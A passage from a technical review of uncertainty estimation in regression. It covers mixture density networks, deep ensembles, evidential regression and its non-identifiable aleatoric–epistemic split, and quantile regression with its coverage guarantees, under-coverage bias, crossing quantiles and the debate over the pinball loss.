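A mixture density network avoids this by training its components together. It is a single network that outputs weights $\pi_k$, means and variances for several Gaussians and minimises

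$$-\log\sum_k \pi_k(x)\,\mathcal N\big(y;\mu_k(x),\sigma_k^2(x)\big).$$

The sum is inside the logarithm, so an outcome needs only one component nearby to get a high density. During training, each outcome affects component $k$ in proportion to

$$r_k=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal N(y;\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)}{\sum_j\pi_j\,\mathcal N(y;\mu_j,\sigma_j^2)},$$

which is the component's share of the predicted density at that outcome. A component that starts slightly to the left therefore responds mostly to outcomes on the left and moves further towards them. In a deep ensemble, every member has to account for every outcome alone. Joint training can still end in a poor solution, but the loss at least rewards components for specialising.

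Researchers often credit deep ensembles with exploring several "modes", which can be confusing here because the term refers to low-loss regions in the space of network weights. Gillis and Trappenberg review evidence that networks with different starting weights do end up in separate regions of this kind. Two networks with very different weights can still predict the same single-peaked distribution for the same input.

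Simulations with two-peaked noise agree with the theory. *Normalizing Flow Ensembles for Rich Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Modeling* (2023) found that ensembles of Gaussian networks handled noise with changing spread well but failed on two-peaked data. It notes that they could capture several peaks in theory, but "there is no guarantee of this". Ensembles of normalizing flows, whose members can each represent two peaks, captured both peaks. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation in Regression Ensemble Models Using Pairwise-Distance Estimators* (2023) trained each Gaussian member on a different resample of the data to increase diversity, but these ensembles were still less expressive than flows on two-peaked data.

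Disagreement among ensemble members widens the interval by the same amount on both sides. If the noise is exponential with mean 1 and disagreement adds 10% to the variance, the share of outcomes above the 90% interval falls from 7.1% to 6.6%, and the share below stays at zero. Disagreement would have to add 47% to the variance to lower the upper share to the stated 5%, and the interval would then cover 95% of outcomes instead of 90%.

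### When misfit counts as noise

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty has a separate weakness, which does not depend on the shape of the noise. As shown earlier, a Gaussian model whose mean is off by $b$ learns the variance $\sigma^2+b^2$. In an ensemble, let $b$ be the error of the average prediction and $\tau^2$ the variance of the members' means around that average. If each member's variance fully reflects its own error, the two estimates are

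$$\text{aleatoric}=\sigma^2+b^2+\tau^2,\qquad \text{epistemic}=\tau^2 .$$

The error that the members share appears only in the aleatoric term. If all five networks miss the same bend in a curve, they agree with each other, so the epistemic term is small, and the error looks like noise. (A network that overfits its training data has the opposite problem, because its training errors are too small and so is its estimate of the noise.)

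In Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, a simulation shows this happening.

The true curve was $\sin\!\big(1/(5(x+0.16)^3)\big)$, which completes about seven and a half cycles between $x=0$ and $x=0.4$ and varies slowly after that. The noise was Gaussian with variance $x^4$, so there was almost none where the curve was hardest to learn. In that region, the ensemble's mean was clearly wrong, its noise estimate was far too high and its epistemic uncertainty was low. Someone reading these estimates would wrongly conclude that more data could not help in the region where the model had most to learn.

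Jiménez and colleagues also measured how much uncertainty the ensemble missed. They generated 20 datasets, trained ten networks on each, and compared the variance across all 200 networks with the variance within an ordinary ensemble.

| Average over the test set | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the means within an ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Variance across networks and datasets | 0.041 | 0.013 |
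| Error of the ensemble's mean | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Gap between estimated and true noise level | 0.235 | 0.122 |

The ensemble captured about a sixth of the variance with 100 points and a third with 500. Its members all train on the same dataset, so their disagreement reflects the randomness of training but not the randomness in sampling the dataset. Training the members on resampled data did not close the gap. The within-ensemble figures varied a lot between runs, so the fall from 0.007 to 0.004 is not reliable on its own, but the plotted estimates also shrink as the dataset grows.

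An error shared by all ensemble members can also put most misses on one side of the interval, so one-sided misses don't prove that the noise is skewed. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and every member predicts a mean that is 1 too low. The ensemble learns a variance of 2, and its 90% interval covers 90.7% of outcomes, but 9.2% of outcomes fall above the interval and only 0.04% fall below it.

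A wrong distribution shape also can't be detected from disagreement between ensemble members. Under exponential noise, the members all converge to the same Gaussian, so the epistemic estimate goes to zero even though the NLL stays 0.42 above the best possible value. Jiménez and colleagues expect the error from a limited model family to vanish for flexible neural networks. This is reasonable for the Gaussian noise they consider, but under skewed noise a network of any size keeps this error if it outputs only a mean and a variance.

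### Evidential regression: four outputs from one network

Training five networks costs five times as much as training one. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, proposed a single network that estimates both kinds of uncertainty in one pass. It still assumes that each outcome comes from a Gaussian, but it treats the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of that Gaussian as unknown and predicts a distribution over them:

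$$\mu\sim\mathcal N(\gamma,\sigma^2/\nu),\qquad \sigma^2\sim\Gamma^{-1}(\alpha,\beta).$$

Together these form the normal-inverse-gamma distribution. The network has four outputs for each input. The first, $\gamma$, is the predicted mean. One can think of $\nu$ as the number of imaginary observations behind that mean, and of $2\alpha$ as the number behind the variance, while $\beta$ sets the scale of the variance. The network keeps $\nu$ and $\beta$ above 0 and $\alpha$ above 1. The two kinds of uncertainty are then

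$$\underbrace{E[\sigma^2]=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}}_{\text{aleatoric}},\qquad \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}[\mu]=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

Nobody observes $\mu$ or $\sigma^2$ directly, so training has to work with the distribution of the outcome itself. Averaging the Gaussian over all values of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ gives a Student-t distribution with centre $\gamma$, squared scale $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$ and $2\alpha$ degrees of freedom. Its variance is exactly the sum of the two uncertainties above. The loss for one case is

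$$\mathcal L=-\log \mathrm{St}\!\left(y;\gamma,\frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha},2\alpha\right)+\lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha).$$

The first term rewards a good fit. The second is the evidence penalty, which discourages high counts of imaginary observations where the network's prediction is wrong. Amini and colleagues first considered pulling the distribution towards one with zero evidence, as similar methods for classification do, but the usual measure of distance is undefined for a zero-evidence distribution. Setting $\lambda$ to zero made the network overconfident, and setting it too high inflated the uncertainty.

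### Heavier tails, but no skew

The Student-t density depends on the outcome only through a squared distance:

$$p(y)\propto\big[2\beta(1+\nu)+\nu(y-\gamma)^2\big]^{-(\alpha+1/2)} .$$

Outcomes equally far above and below $\gamma$ therefore have the same density, whatever the four outputs are. The density also has only one peak. A small $\alpha$ gives it heavier tails than a Gaussian, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches a Gaussian.

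Heavier tails can make the upper limit worse when the noise has one long tail. For example, fitting a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom ($\alpha=2$) to exponential noise with mean 1, by likelihood alone and with unlimited data, gives a centre of about 0.78 and a variance of about 0.88, although the true mean and variance are both 1. A heavy-tailed curve gives distant outcomes more probability, so they have less influence on its centre and width. No outcomes fall below the intervals in the table.

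| Interval | Stated share above | Above, Gaussian model | Above, Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 7.1% | 11.2% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 7.3% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

The Student-t interval is better than the Gaussian one only at the 99% level, and even there outcomes exceed its upper limit more than four times as often as the stated rate. The Student-t also lacks the one guarantee that the Gaussian model has under skewed noise, which is that its mean and variance are correct.

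Heavy tails do not help when the noise has two equal peaks. The noise with peaks at −2 and 2 has a kurtosis of 1.2, far below the Gaussian value of 3, so the likelihood favours a large $\alpha$ and the prediction moves towards the Gaussian one. Learning an asymmetric shape would require replacing the likelihood, as evidential quantile regression does.

### The training loss does not determine the split

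Another criticism of evidential regression applies even when the noise is symmetric and has a single peak. The network has four outputs, but the Student-t distribution it predicts has only three parameters (centre, scale and degrees of freedom). *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) points out that many combinations of $\nu$ and $\beta$ therefore give exactly the same prediction. In the table below, $\alpha=3$ throughout and every row describes the same Student-t distribution, with a variance of 2.

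| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Evidence $2\nu+\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 21 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 1/9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

All three rows give every outcome the same density, so the likelihood cannot distinguish them on any dataset. Only the evidence penalty differs between them, and it is always lowest for the smallest $\nu$. If training reached the true minimum of the loss, $\nu$ would approach zero and the network would attribute practically all the variance to epistemic uncertainty, even with unlimited data and pure noise.

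This fault occurs even when the noise is perfectly Gaussian, as Meinert and colleagues demonstrated. They repeated a test from the original paper, with 1,000 points on the curve $x^3$ and noise with a standard deviation of 3, and trained 50 networks. The width of the Student-t came out close to the true value of 3, but the aleatoric estimate, expressed as a standard deviation, peaked at only about 0.7.

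The epistemic estimate still often looks sensible, rising where there is no training data. Meinert and colleagues attribute this to how fast the network learns. Large errors early in training push $\nu$ down quickly through the penalty. Where the network fits the data sooner, $\nu$ falls less before training ends. The epistemic estimate therefore partly reflects how slowly the network learned each region. Its relative size can be informative, but its numerical value has no standard statistical meaning.

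The penalty also depends on the raw error $|y-\gamma|$, which includes noise. In a second test, the noise variance was 100 times higher on one side of a narrow spike than on the other, and some of that difference leaked into the epistemic estimate. In ensembles, model error instead leaks into the noise estimate. Dividing the error by the predicted width reduced the leak into the epistemic estimate. Meinert and colleagues also proposed using the width of the Student-t as the aleatoric estimate and $1/\sqrt\nu$ as a relative measure of epistemic uncertainty, but state that this does not fundamentally fix the problem.

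Benchmarks based on NLL cannot detect the fault, because NLL depends only on the Student-t. On nine real datasets, Amini and colleagues' method matched or beat deep ensembles on NLL, within statistical error, and was roughly three to five times as fast. These results are evidence about the whole predictive distribution, but not about how the method divides its variance. Likewise, an interval taken from the full Student-t can have good coverage even if the split is meaningless, whereas an interval based on the epistemic part alone depends on the split and can then have poor coverage.

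The split is inaccurate when researchers can check it. In the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues, the gap between the evidential method's estimated noise level and the true one grew from 0.75 to 0.97 as the training set grew from 100 to 500 points, while the gap for ensembles halved.

### The "mirage" paper and the defenders' reply

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* that a wide class of evidential losses trains the network to match a fixed target distribution, whose spread depends on a setting the researcher chooses and not on the number of training cases. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but under these losses it converges to a constant. In their experiments, the estimated epistemic uncertainty hardly changed with sample size, even as accuracy improved. The aleatoric estimate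 also varied with that setting, although the noise in the data was the same.

Their analysis mainly concerns classification, though they extend parts of it to some regression methods. The argument about the four outputs applies more directly to the loss of Amini and colleagues. Shen and colleagues still regard evidential methods as efficient detectors of unfamiliar inputs. To give the uncertainty estimates a statistical basis, they propose training many models on different subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to imitate the spread of those models. This brings back much of the training that evidential methods were meant to avoid.

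Defenders of evidential methods mostly accept the mathematics but dispute what it implies. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the classification version a Bayesian interpretation. A fully Bayesian model would have three sources of uncertainty: noise, uncertainty about the outcome's distribution at a given input, and uncertainty about the network's weights. Evidential methods fix the weights at a single estimate, so they measure the second source. On this interpretation, the measured uncertainty need not vanish with more data, and Liu, Gao and colleagues agree that it doesn't. The position is coherent, but accepting it means giving up the claim that made the method attractive, that one network could show how much there is still to learn from more data. It also doesn't address the free choice of $\nu$ in regression.

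Others defend the method as useful in practice. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) concedes that the training loss does not lead to the right spread. It treats the result as a heuristic and prevents collapse by stopping training early and adding a term that rewards spread. *ELECTRIC* (2026), on reconstructing medical CT scans, judges its evidential outputs by their calibration, their correlation with actual errors and the quality of the final images. Meinert and colleagues make a similar concession. The exact value matters less if high uncertainty only triggers a review by a person, so a reliable ranking is enough for that use, but not for a dispatcher who needs a 5% chance of lateness.

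*Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), a physics study, also notes that the likelihood leaves the evidential outputs ambiguous, and adds a regularisation term to the loss to address this. Another option would be to tie two of the outputs, for example by setting $\nu=2\alpha$. The three remaining outputs then correspond to the three parameters of the Student-t, so the likelihood determines them. But the epistemic share of the variance is $1/(1+\nu)$, which now depends only on how heavy the tails are. Under Gaussian noise with unlimited data, $\alpha$ grows without limit and the share goes to zero, as it should. If the noise follows a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom, $\alpha$ settles at 2 and $\nu$ at 4, and the model attributes 20% of the variance to epistemic uncertainty however much data it has.

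## Theory: what quantile regression learns and where its guarantee stops

Quantile regression learns the correct endpoints of an interval at every input, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, whether the noise is Gaussian, skewed or two-peaked. The guarantee weakens when data is limited, and large networks trained on small datasets can miss their stated coverage by a wide margin.

### Why the pinball loss leads to a quantile

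Minimising absolute errors, an idea from the 18th century, estimates a median. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, extended it to other quantiles by weighting errors in the two directions unequally. For a level $\tau$, an outcome $y$ and a prediction $q$, the pinball loss is

$$\rho_\tau(y,q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

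At $\tau=0.95$, the loss is 0.95 for a prediction that is a minute too low and 0.05 for one that is a minute too high. The model therefore minimizes its loss by predicting a value that few outcomes exceed.

To see exactly how high, take a single input and let $F$ be the cumulative distribution of the outcome there. Raising $q$ slightly adds $1-\tau$ per unit to the loss for every outcome below $q$ and saves $\tau$ per unit for every outcome above it. The derivative of the expected loss is therefore

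$$\frac{d}{dq}E[\rho_\tau(Y,q)]=(1-\tau)F(q)-\tau\,(1-F(q))=F(q)-\tau .$$

This derivative is negative while too few outcomes are below $q$ and positive once too many are, so the loss is lowest where $F(q)=\tau$, which defines the $\tau$ quantile. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of $F$ or require finite variance.

A similar result holds for a finite dataset. Suppose a linear model with an intercept has $p$ coefficients, and $N$ of the $n$ training outcomes are strictly below the fit. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, shows that, barring coincidences in the data,

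$$\frac{N}{n}\le\tau\le\frac{N+p}{n}.$$

With 1,000 cases, 10 coefficients and $\tau=0.95$, between 940 and 950 training outcomes are strictly below the fit. This guarantee covers only the overall share in the training data, and doesn't extend to new data. A model that predicts the same number for every input can also satisfy it, like the climatological forecaster in the earlier simulation.

Quantiles have two other properties that help with skewed outcomes. First, a quantile doesn't change when an outcome already above it increases. If a delay of 60 minutes were mistakenly recorded as 600, a 95% limit of 30 minutes would stay the same, but a Gaussian model's variance could increase greatly. Second, applying an increasing transformation to an outcome transforms its quantiles in the same way. A modeller can therefore predict quantiles of the logarithm of a delay and convert them back to minutes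 without adding error, which does not work for means.

### The worked examples again

For exponential noise with mean 1, $F(y)=1-e^{-y}$, so the $\tau$ quantile is $-\ln(1-\tau)$. For the noise with peaks at −2 and 2, the 95% quantile is the point that leaves 10% of the right-hand peak above it, which is $2+1.28\times0.5=2.64$. The table also includes the example of the level crossing that is closed for one trip in ten.

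| Noise | Gaussian 90% interval | Outcomes below and above | Quantile regression, 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | −0.64 to 2.64 | 0% and 7.1% | 0.05 to 3.00 |
| Peaks at −2 and 2 | −3.39 to 3.39 | 0.14% and 0.14% | −2.64 to 2.64 |
| Level crossing | 13.4 to 29.6 minutes | 0% and 10% | 16.8 to 35.0 minutes |

In each row, the quantile interval leaves 5% of outcomes on each side. A dispatcher who plans around 35 minutes instead of 29.6 will be late on 5% of trips, as intended. Quantile regression also handles the earlier example where noise was skewed right at half the inputs and left at the other half, because it can place both ends of the interval correctly at each input instead of only on average. The interval for the two-peaked noise still includes the nearly empty gap in the middle, but that is a limitation of reporting a single interval.

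### Why this does not assume Laplace noise

The pinball loss is also a negative log-likelihood, up to a constant. The matching distribution is the asymmetric Laplace,

$$f_\tau(y)=\tau(1-\tau)\,e^{-\rho_\tau(y,q)},$$

which has a sharp peak at $q$ and falls off exponentially at a different rate on each side. It is easy to conclude that quantile regression works only for noise of this shape. But maximising this likelihood and minimising the pinball loss give the same $q$, and the derivation above holds for any noise. The Gaussian likelihood is similar in this respect, since it recovers the correct mean and variance even when the noise isn't Gaussian.

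However, only $q$ is right, and the rest of the fitted curve can be badly wrong. Suppose we fit an asymmetric Laplace with $\tau=0.95$ and an adjustable scale to the exponential noise. With unlimited data, the fitted curve peaks at the true 95% quantile, 3.00, but it assigns a 35% probability to negative outcomes, which never occur. Its 5% quantile is −5.8 instead of 0.05. Quantile regression avoids this error because it minimises a separate loss for the 5% level and never uses the rest of the curve.

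Komunjer's *Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Conditional Quantiles* shows that, if the quantile model is correctly specified, the estimate is consistent exactly when the likelihood belongs to a family Komunjer calls "tick-exponential". This family includes the asymmetric Laplace and plays the same role for quantiles as the linear-exponential family does for means.

The shape does matter when Bayesian methods use this likelihood to express uncertainty about the quantile itself. *On posterior concentration rates for Bayesian quantile regression* (Sriram and Ramamoorthi, 2018) gives conditions under which the estimated quantile approaches the true one at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate, even though the likelihood is wrong. But the credible intervals around the estimate are valid only if the analyst corrects the posterior variance.

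### Averaging over all levels gives CRPS

A model that outputs every quantile describes the whole distribution, and its pinball loss averaged over all levels is half its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). To show this, split the CRPS integral at the outcome $y$:

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{y}\hat F(z)^2dz+\int_y^\infty(1-\hat F(z))^2dz .$$

For each $z$ below $y$, $\hat F(z)^2$ equals the integral of $2\tau$ over all levels whose quantile is below $z$. Integrating over $z$ first gives $2\int\tau\,(y-\hat q_\tau)\,d\tau$ over the quantiles below $y$. The second term works the same way with $1-\tau$, and together they give

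$$\text{CRPS}(\hat F,y)=2\int_0^1\rho_\tau(y,\hat q_\tau)\,d\tau .$$

Minimising the average pinball loss therefore means minimising a proper score, but errors in the tails have little effect on that average. Under exponential noise, the expected CRPS is 0.500 for the true distribution and 0.526 for the Gaussian model, a gap of only 5%, although outcomes exceed the upper limit of the Gaussian 99% interval more than five times as often as they should.

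### Sparse tails and gaps

How much data a quantile needs depends on how many outcomes fall near it. Among $n$ independent outcomes from one distribution, the share below the true $\tau$ quantile varies from sample to sample with variance $\tau(1-\tau)/n$. Dividing by the squared density converts this into the units of the outcome:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat q_\tau)\approx\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n\,f(q_\tau)^2}.$$

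The table applies this to 1,000 outcomes with exponential noise.

| Level | True quantile | Standard error | Share of outcomes above the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.007 | 95% ± 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 50% ± 1.6 |
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.14 | 5% ± 0.7 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 0.31 | 1% ± 0.3 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.0 | 0.1% ± 0.1 |

The estimate of the 95% quantile is about 19 times less precise than the estimate of the 5% quantile, because outcomes are much sparser near the 95% quantile. The estimate of the 99.9% quantile depends on roughly one outcome in the sample. The problem is worse in regression, because few cases share the same inputs and the estimate has to rely on cases with similar ones.

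A Gaussian model uses every outcome to estimate its limits, which makes them more precise when the noise is Gaussian. Quantile regression then needs about 1.9 times as many cases for the same precision at the 95% level and 3.8 times as many at the 99% level. If the noise is exponential, the Gaussian 95% limit is 0.35 standard deviations too low however much data there is. But with fewer than about 75 cases, by the same kind of approximation, its expected squared error is still smaller than that of the sample quantile. Strong skew is therefore not enough reason to prefer quantile regression on very small datasets.

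The formula breaks down in the gap between two peaks. The median of the noise with peaks at −2 and 2 is 0, where the density is only 0.00027. With 1,000 outcomes, the formula gives a standard error of 59, although nearly all outcomes are between −4 and 4. In practice, one peak gets slightly more than half the outcomes by chance, and the estimated median lands on that peak's inner slope, typically near −1 or 1. This hardly affects calibration, since 48.9% of outcomes are below −1 and 51.1% are below 1. But someone who uses the median as a point prediction could see it jump between the peaks for nearly identical inputs.

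### Too little coverage on new data

The sampling errors above can put a quantile too high or too low. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, found that in a model with many inputs there is also a systematic error, always in the same direction. They studied linear quantile regression on data that truly follow a linear model, with Gaussian inputs and noise of almost any smooth shape. With $d$ inputs and $n$ training cases, both large and with $d/n$ small, the share of new outcomes below the estimated $\alpha$ quantile is about

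$$\alpha-\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\right)\frac dn\qquad(\alpha>\tfrac12).$$

With ten cases per input, a 90% quantile covers about 86% of new outcomes and a 95% quantile covers 90.5%, so outcomes exceed the 95% quantile almost twice as often as the stated 5%. The lower quantiles err by the same amount in the opposite direction, so an interval from the 5% to the 95% quantile would cover about 81% of outcomes instead of 90%.

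The main cause of under-coverage is error in the estimated slopes, which makes the predicted quantile too low for some inputs and too high for others. In the upper tail, the low predictions lose more coverage than the high ones gain. For example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a 95% quantile of 1.645. If the prediction is 0.5 too low for half the inputs and 0.5 too high for the rest, it covers 87.4% of the first half and 98.4% of the second, or 92.9% overall. Errors in the intercept can raise or lower coverage, depending on the noise, but Bai and colleagues prove that the slope errors have the larger effect in their setting.

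Coverage on the training data does not reveal this bias, because fitting the model keeps that coverage close to $\tau$. The bias becomes extreme when there are far more input variables than training cases. Under symmetric noise, gradient descent then produces a model that passes through every training outcome and covers about 50% of new outcomes, whatever quantile level it was meant to predict.

Bai and colleagues also trained linear models and networks with two hidden layers to predict the 90% quantile on six real datasets. The table gives the percentage of test outcomes that fell below the predicted quantile, and the target is 90%.

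| Dataset | Training cases | Linear | Network, width 64 | Network, width 512 | Width 512, training only the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and crime | 1,599 | 88.6 | 76.5 | 63.1 | 87.9 |
| Student achievement | 1,728 | 89.5 | 83.1 | 69.7 | 88.1 |
| Bike sharing | 8,708 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Medical spending, panel 19 | 12,628 | 90.1 | 85.5 | 78.6 | 89.0 |
| Medical spending, panel 20 | 14,032 | 90.1 | 86.5 | 80.8 | 89.6 |
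| Medical spending, panel 21 | 12,524 | 90.0 | 83.8 | 73.1 | 89.2 |

The larger network did worse than the smaller one on every dataset, even with more than 12,000 cases. Training only the last layer removed most of the shortfall (last column), which fits the same explanation, although the theorem does not cover networks. To test whether a wrong model caused the milder shortfall of linear models, the researchers cut down one medical dataset and replaced its outcomes with ones generated from a linear model. Coverage fell short by a similar amount with real and generated outcomes.

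Gaussian models can also overfit, as Nix and Weigend found with their laser network. But an unregularised quantile network has no protection against overfitting. Bai and colleagues see their result as a reason to adjust quantiles on held-out data, as conformalized quantile regression does.

### Crossing quantiles

A true 95% quantile can't be below the 90% quantile, but estimates can be, especially if a separate model predicts each level. Linear models are particularly prone to this. Suppose the estimated 5% quantile of a travel time is $4+0.8d$ minutes for a distance of $d$ kilometres and the estimated 95% quantile is $2+2d$. The lines cross at about 1.7 kilometres, and for shorter trips the lower limit is above the upper one. At one kilometre, the limits are 4.8 and 4.0 minutes. Koenker notes that the same happens in linear models of time series whose slopes differ between levels, so one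 should treat them as local approximations at best.

The simplest remedy is to sort the predictions. Suppose a model predicts $a$ at level $\tau_1$ and $b$ at a higher level $\tau_2$, but $a>b$. Swapping them lowers the combined pinball loss by

$$(\tau_2-\tau_1)(a-b),$$

whatever the outcome turns out to be. Sorting therefore never makes the total loss worse. Another option is to have the network output the lowest quantile and a series of positive steps up to the others, which rules out crossing from the start. Neither remedy deals with the underlying estimation error, so quantiles in the right order can still have the wrong coverage.

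### One network for every level

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz (2018), in *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning*, proposed simultaneous quantile regression (SQR), which trains one network for all levels. The level is an extra input, so the network computes a function $\hat f(x,\tau)$, and training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n E_{\tau\sim U[0,1]}\big[\rho_\tau(y_i,\hat f(x_i,\tau))\big].$$

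In practice, the algorithm draws a new random level for each case in every batch. By the identity above, this loss is half the average CRPS when the quantiles are in order. Learning the levels together made quantile crossing much less common in a simulation with ten inputs, although the loss does not prevent it.

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz state that SQR can model skewed, multimodal and heteroscedastic noise. This follows in principle from the derivation of the pinball loss, but in practice networks have difficulty with two peaks. For the noise with peaks at −2 and 2, the true quantile rises from −1 to 1 as the level goes from 48.9% to 51.1%. A network whose output changes smoothly with $\tau$ is likely to spread this jump over a wider range of levels, which assigns too much probability to the gap between the peaks. Extreme tails are difficult for a different reason, which is that only one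 in a hundred randomly drawn levels is above 0.99.

Their main experiment doesn't test the claim about shape, because it measured only coverage and width. On eight standard public datasets, SQR's 95% intervals covered 92% to 95% of test outcomes on average, and an ordinary Gaussian network's covered 93% to 96%. SQR's intervals were narrower on five datasets and wider on two, often by less than the variation between runs. The comparison also included only models whose intervals had covered 92.5% to 97.5% of a validation set, which excluded the worst failures of every method.

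### The case against the pinball loss

Chung, Neiswanger and colleagues argue in *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2021) that flexible networks trained with the pinball loss predict distributions that are too narrow. They first prove that for any model that is perfectly calibrated on a finite dataset, there is another model with a lower pinball loss at every quantile level but worse calibration.

The proof raises a single prediction, for a training case whose outcome is above its predicted quantile, to a point just past the outcome where the loss for that case is half what it was. With 100 cases and $\tau=0.95$, the share of outcomes below their predicted quantiles rises from 95% to 96%, so calibration worsens although the loss improves. This doesn't contradict the derivation of the pinball loss, which concerns the expected loss over all possible outcomes. The proof requires a model flexible enough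 to change its prediction for one case alone, and it doesn't show that training will find the worse-calibrated model.

Chung and colleagues provide more direct evidence from an experiment on a housing dataset. They replaced each outcome with a network's prediction plus uniform noise, so they knew the true spread. As they trained SQR, its pinball loss on test data kept falling while its calibration on the same data got worse. When validation loss was lowest, the predicted distributions were narrower than the true noise, so stopping training early, the usual defence against overfitting, would not have prevented overly narrow predictions.

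Regularisation did not reliably help either. In the appendix to *Beyond Pinball Loss*, the best of three standard techniques improved SQR's calibration on only three of eight datasets. A likely reason is that regularisation makes the network smoother in $\tau$ as well as in the other inputs, which pulls the quantiles closer together.

Chung and colleagues propose four alternatives:

- Model-agnostic quantile regression (MAQR) first fits a model for the mean. For each training case, it collects the residuals of nearby cases, calculates their quantiles and trains a second model to predict these. With many inputs, few cases are close enough for this to work well.
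- A calibration loss checks what share of outcomes is below each predicted quantile and pushes the quantile up or down accordingly. A second term penalises width, because otherwise the model could ignore its inputs and still be calibrated on average.
- The interval score adds the width of a central interval to a penalty for each miss, in proportion to its distance from the interval.
- Group batching trains on batches of similar cases instead of random ones, so that the model has to be calibrated within each group. It works with any of the losses.

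The interval score is less of a departure than the paper's title suggests. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with a stated miss rate $\alpha$, it equals

$$S_\alpha=\frac2\alpha\Big[\rho_{\alpha/2}(y,l)+\rho_{1-\alpha/2}(y,u)\Big],$$

which is the pinball loss at the two ends, with more weight on wide intervals. Averaged over all levels, it therefore puts more emphasis on the tails than SQR does.

The researchers tested the methods on eight public datasets and on ten measurements of plasma in a fusion reactor, each with 468 inputs. The table shows the average of the mean absolute gap between stated and observed shares, in percentage points. The Gaussian method trains a network with the Gaussian NLL plus a calibration term.

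| Method | Eight public datasets | Ten fusion measurements |
|---|---|---|
| SQR | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Gaussian with calibration term | 7.7 | 12.6 |
| Interval score | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Calibration loss | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| MAQR | 3.8 | not tested |

All the alternatives were better calibrated than SQR on average. Part of their advantage may come from group batching, which the researchers used with the interval score and the calibration loss but not with SQR. In a separate test, group batching improved SQR's calibration on seven of the eight public datasets.

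It is less clear that the pinball loss itself is to blame. On the public datasets, MAQR also had a lower test pinball loss than SQR in seven of eight cases, although only SQR trains on that loss directly. SQR evidently overfitted or trained poorly there, because a better-calibrated model also had a lower pinball loss. On the fusion data, however, SQR had the lowest pinball loss for all ten measurements but was usually less well calibrated than the model trained on the calibration loss. A user who cared most about calibration would have chosen the wrong method there by comparing pinball losses.

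In the fusion results, the Gaussian method's error was more than twice SQR's, so they don't support returning to a Gaussian model. Chung and colleagues suspect that the method's assumption about the noise caused the larger error.

### A single quantile network has no epistemic uncertainty

The distance between two predicted quantiles estimates the spread of the noise, not how far off the quantiles themselves might be. For an input unlike anything in the training data, the network still outputs a 5% and a 95% quantile, and they may be close together. Estimating epistemic uncertainty therefore requires a separate method.

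To detect unfamiliar cases, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz use a separate method called orthonormal certificates. They train a set of simple functions to output zero on the network's internal features for every training case. If the outputs are far from zero on a new case, the case is probably unfamiliar. Such outputs can trigger a warning, but their scale is unrelated to the minutes or prices being predicted. The researchers leave combining them with the quantiles to future work.

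Another remedy is an ensemble of quantile networks. Unlike the members of a Gaussian deep ensemble, each network can represent skew, so the ensemble can too. The appendix to *Beyond Pinball Loss* describes a version in which each of $M$ networks starts from different random weights and trains on a different resample of the data. For each end of the interval, one calculates the average prediction $\bar q$ and the standard deviation $s$ across networks, and then widens the interval:

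$$\hat l=\bar q_{\alpha/2}-z\,\frac{s_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt M},\qquad \hat u=\bar q_{1-\alpha/2}+z\,\frac{s_{1-\alpha/2}}{\sqrt M}.$$

The extra margin is necessary because averaging quantiles does not by itself widen an interval. If two networks predict intervals of 10 to 20 minutes and 20 to 30 minutes, the averaged interval is 15 to 25 minutes, which is no wider than either.

The researchers tested this by swapping the training and test sets, which left about one training case for every seven test cases. The ensemble reduced the shortfall in coverage to zero or nearly zero. But their measure penalised only intervals that covered too little, so widening them could only improve the score.

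The division by $\sqrt M$ is also questionable. With $z=1.96$, five networks widen each end by $0.88s$ and 100 networks by only $0.20s$, although training more networks adds no information about the world. The formula describes how precisely the ensemble's average is known, not how far that average is from the true quantile. Using $s$ without the division would avoid this, but the margin would still need checking on held-out data. Other options are pooling the networks' predicted distributions, as deep ensembles do, and a Bayesian treatment of the network's last layer. Any ensemble will still miss errors that all its members share.

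## Theory: which interval to report when noise is skewed or has several peaks

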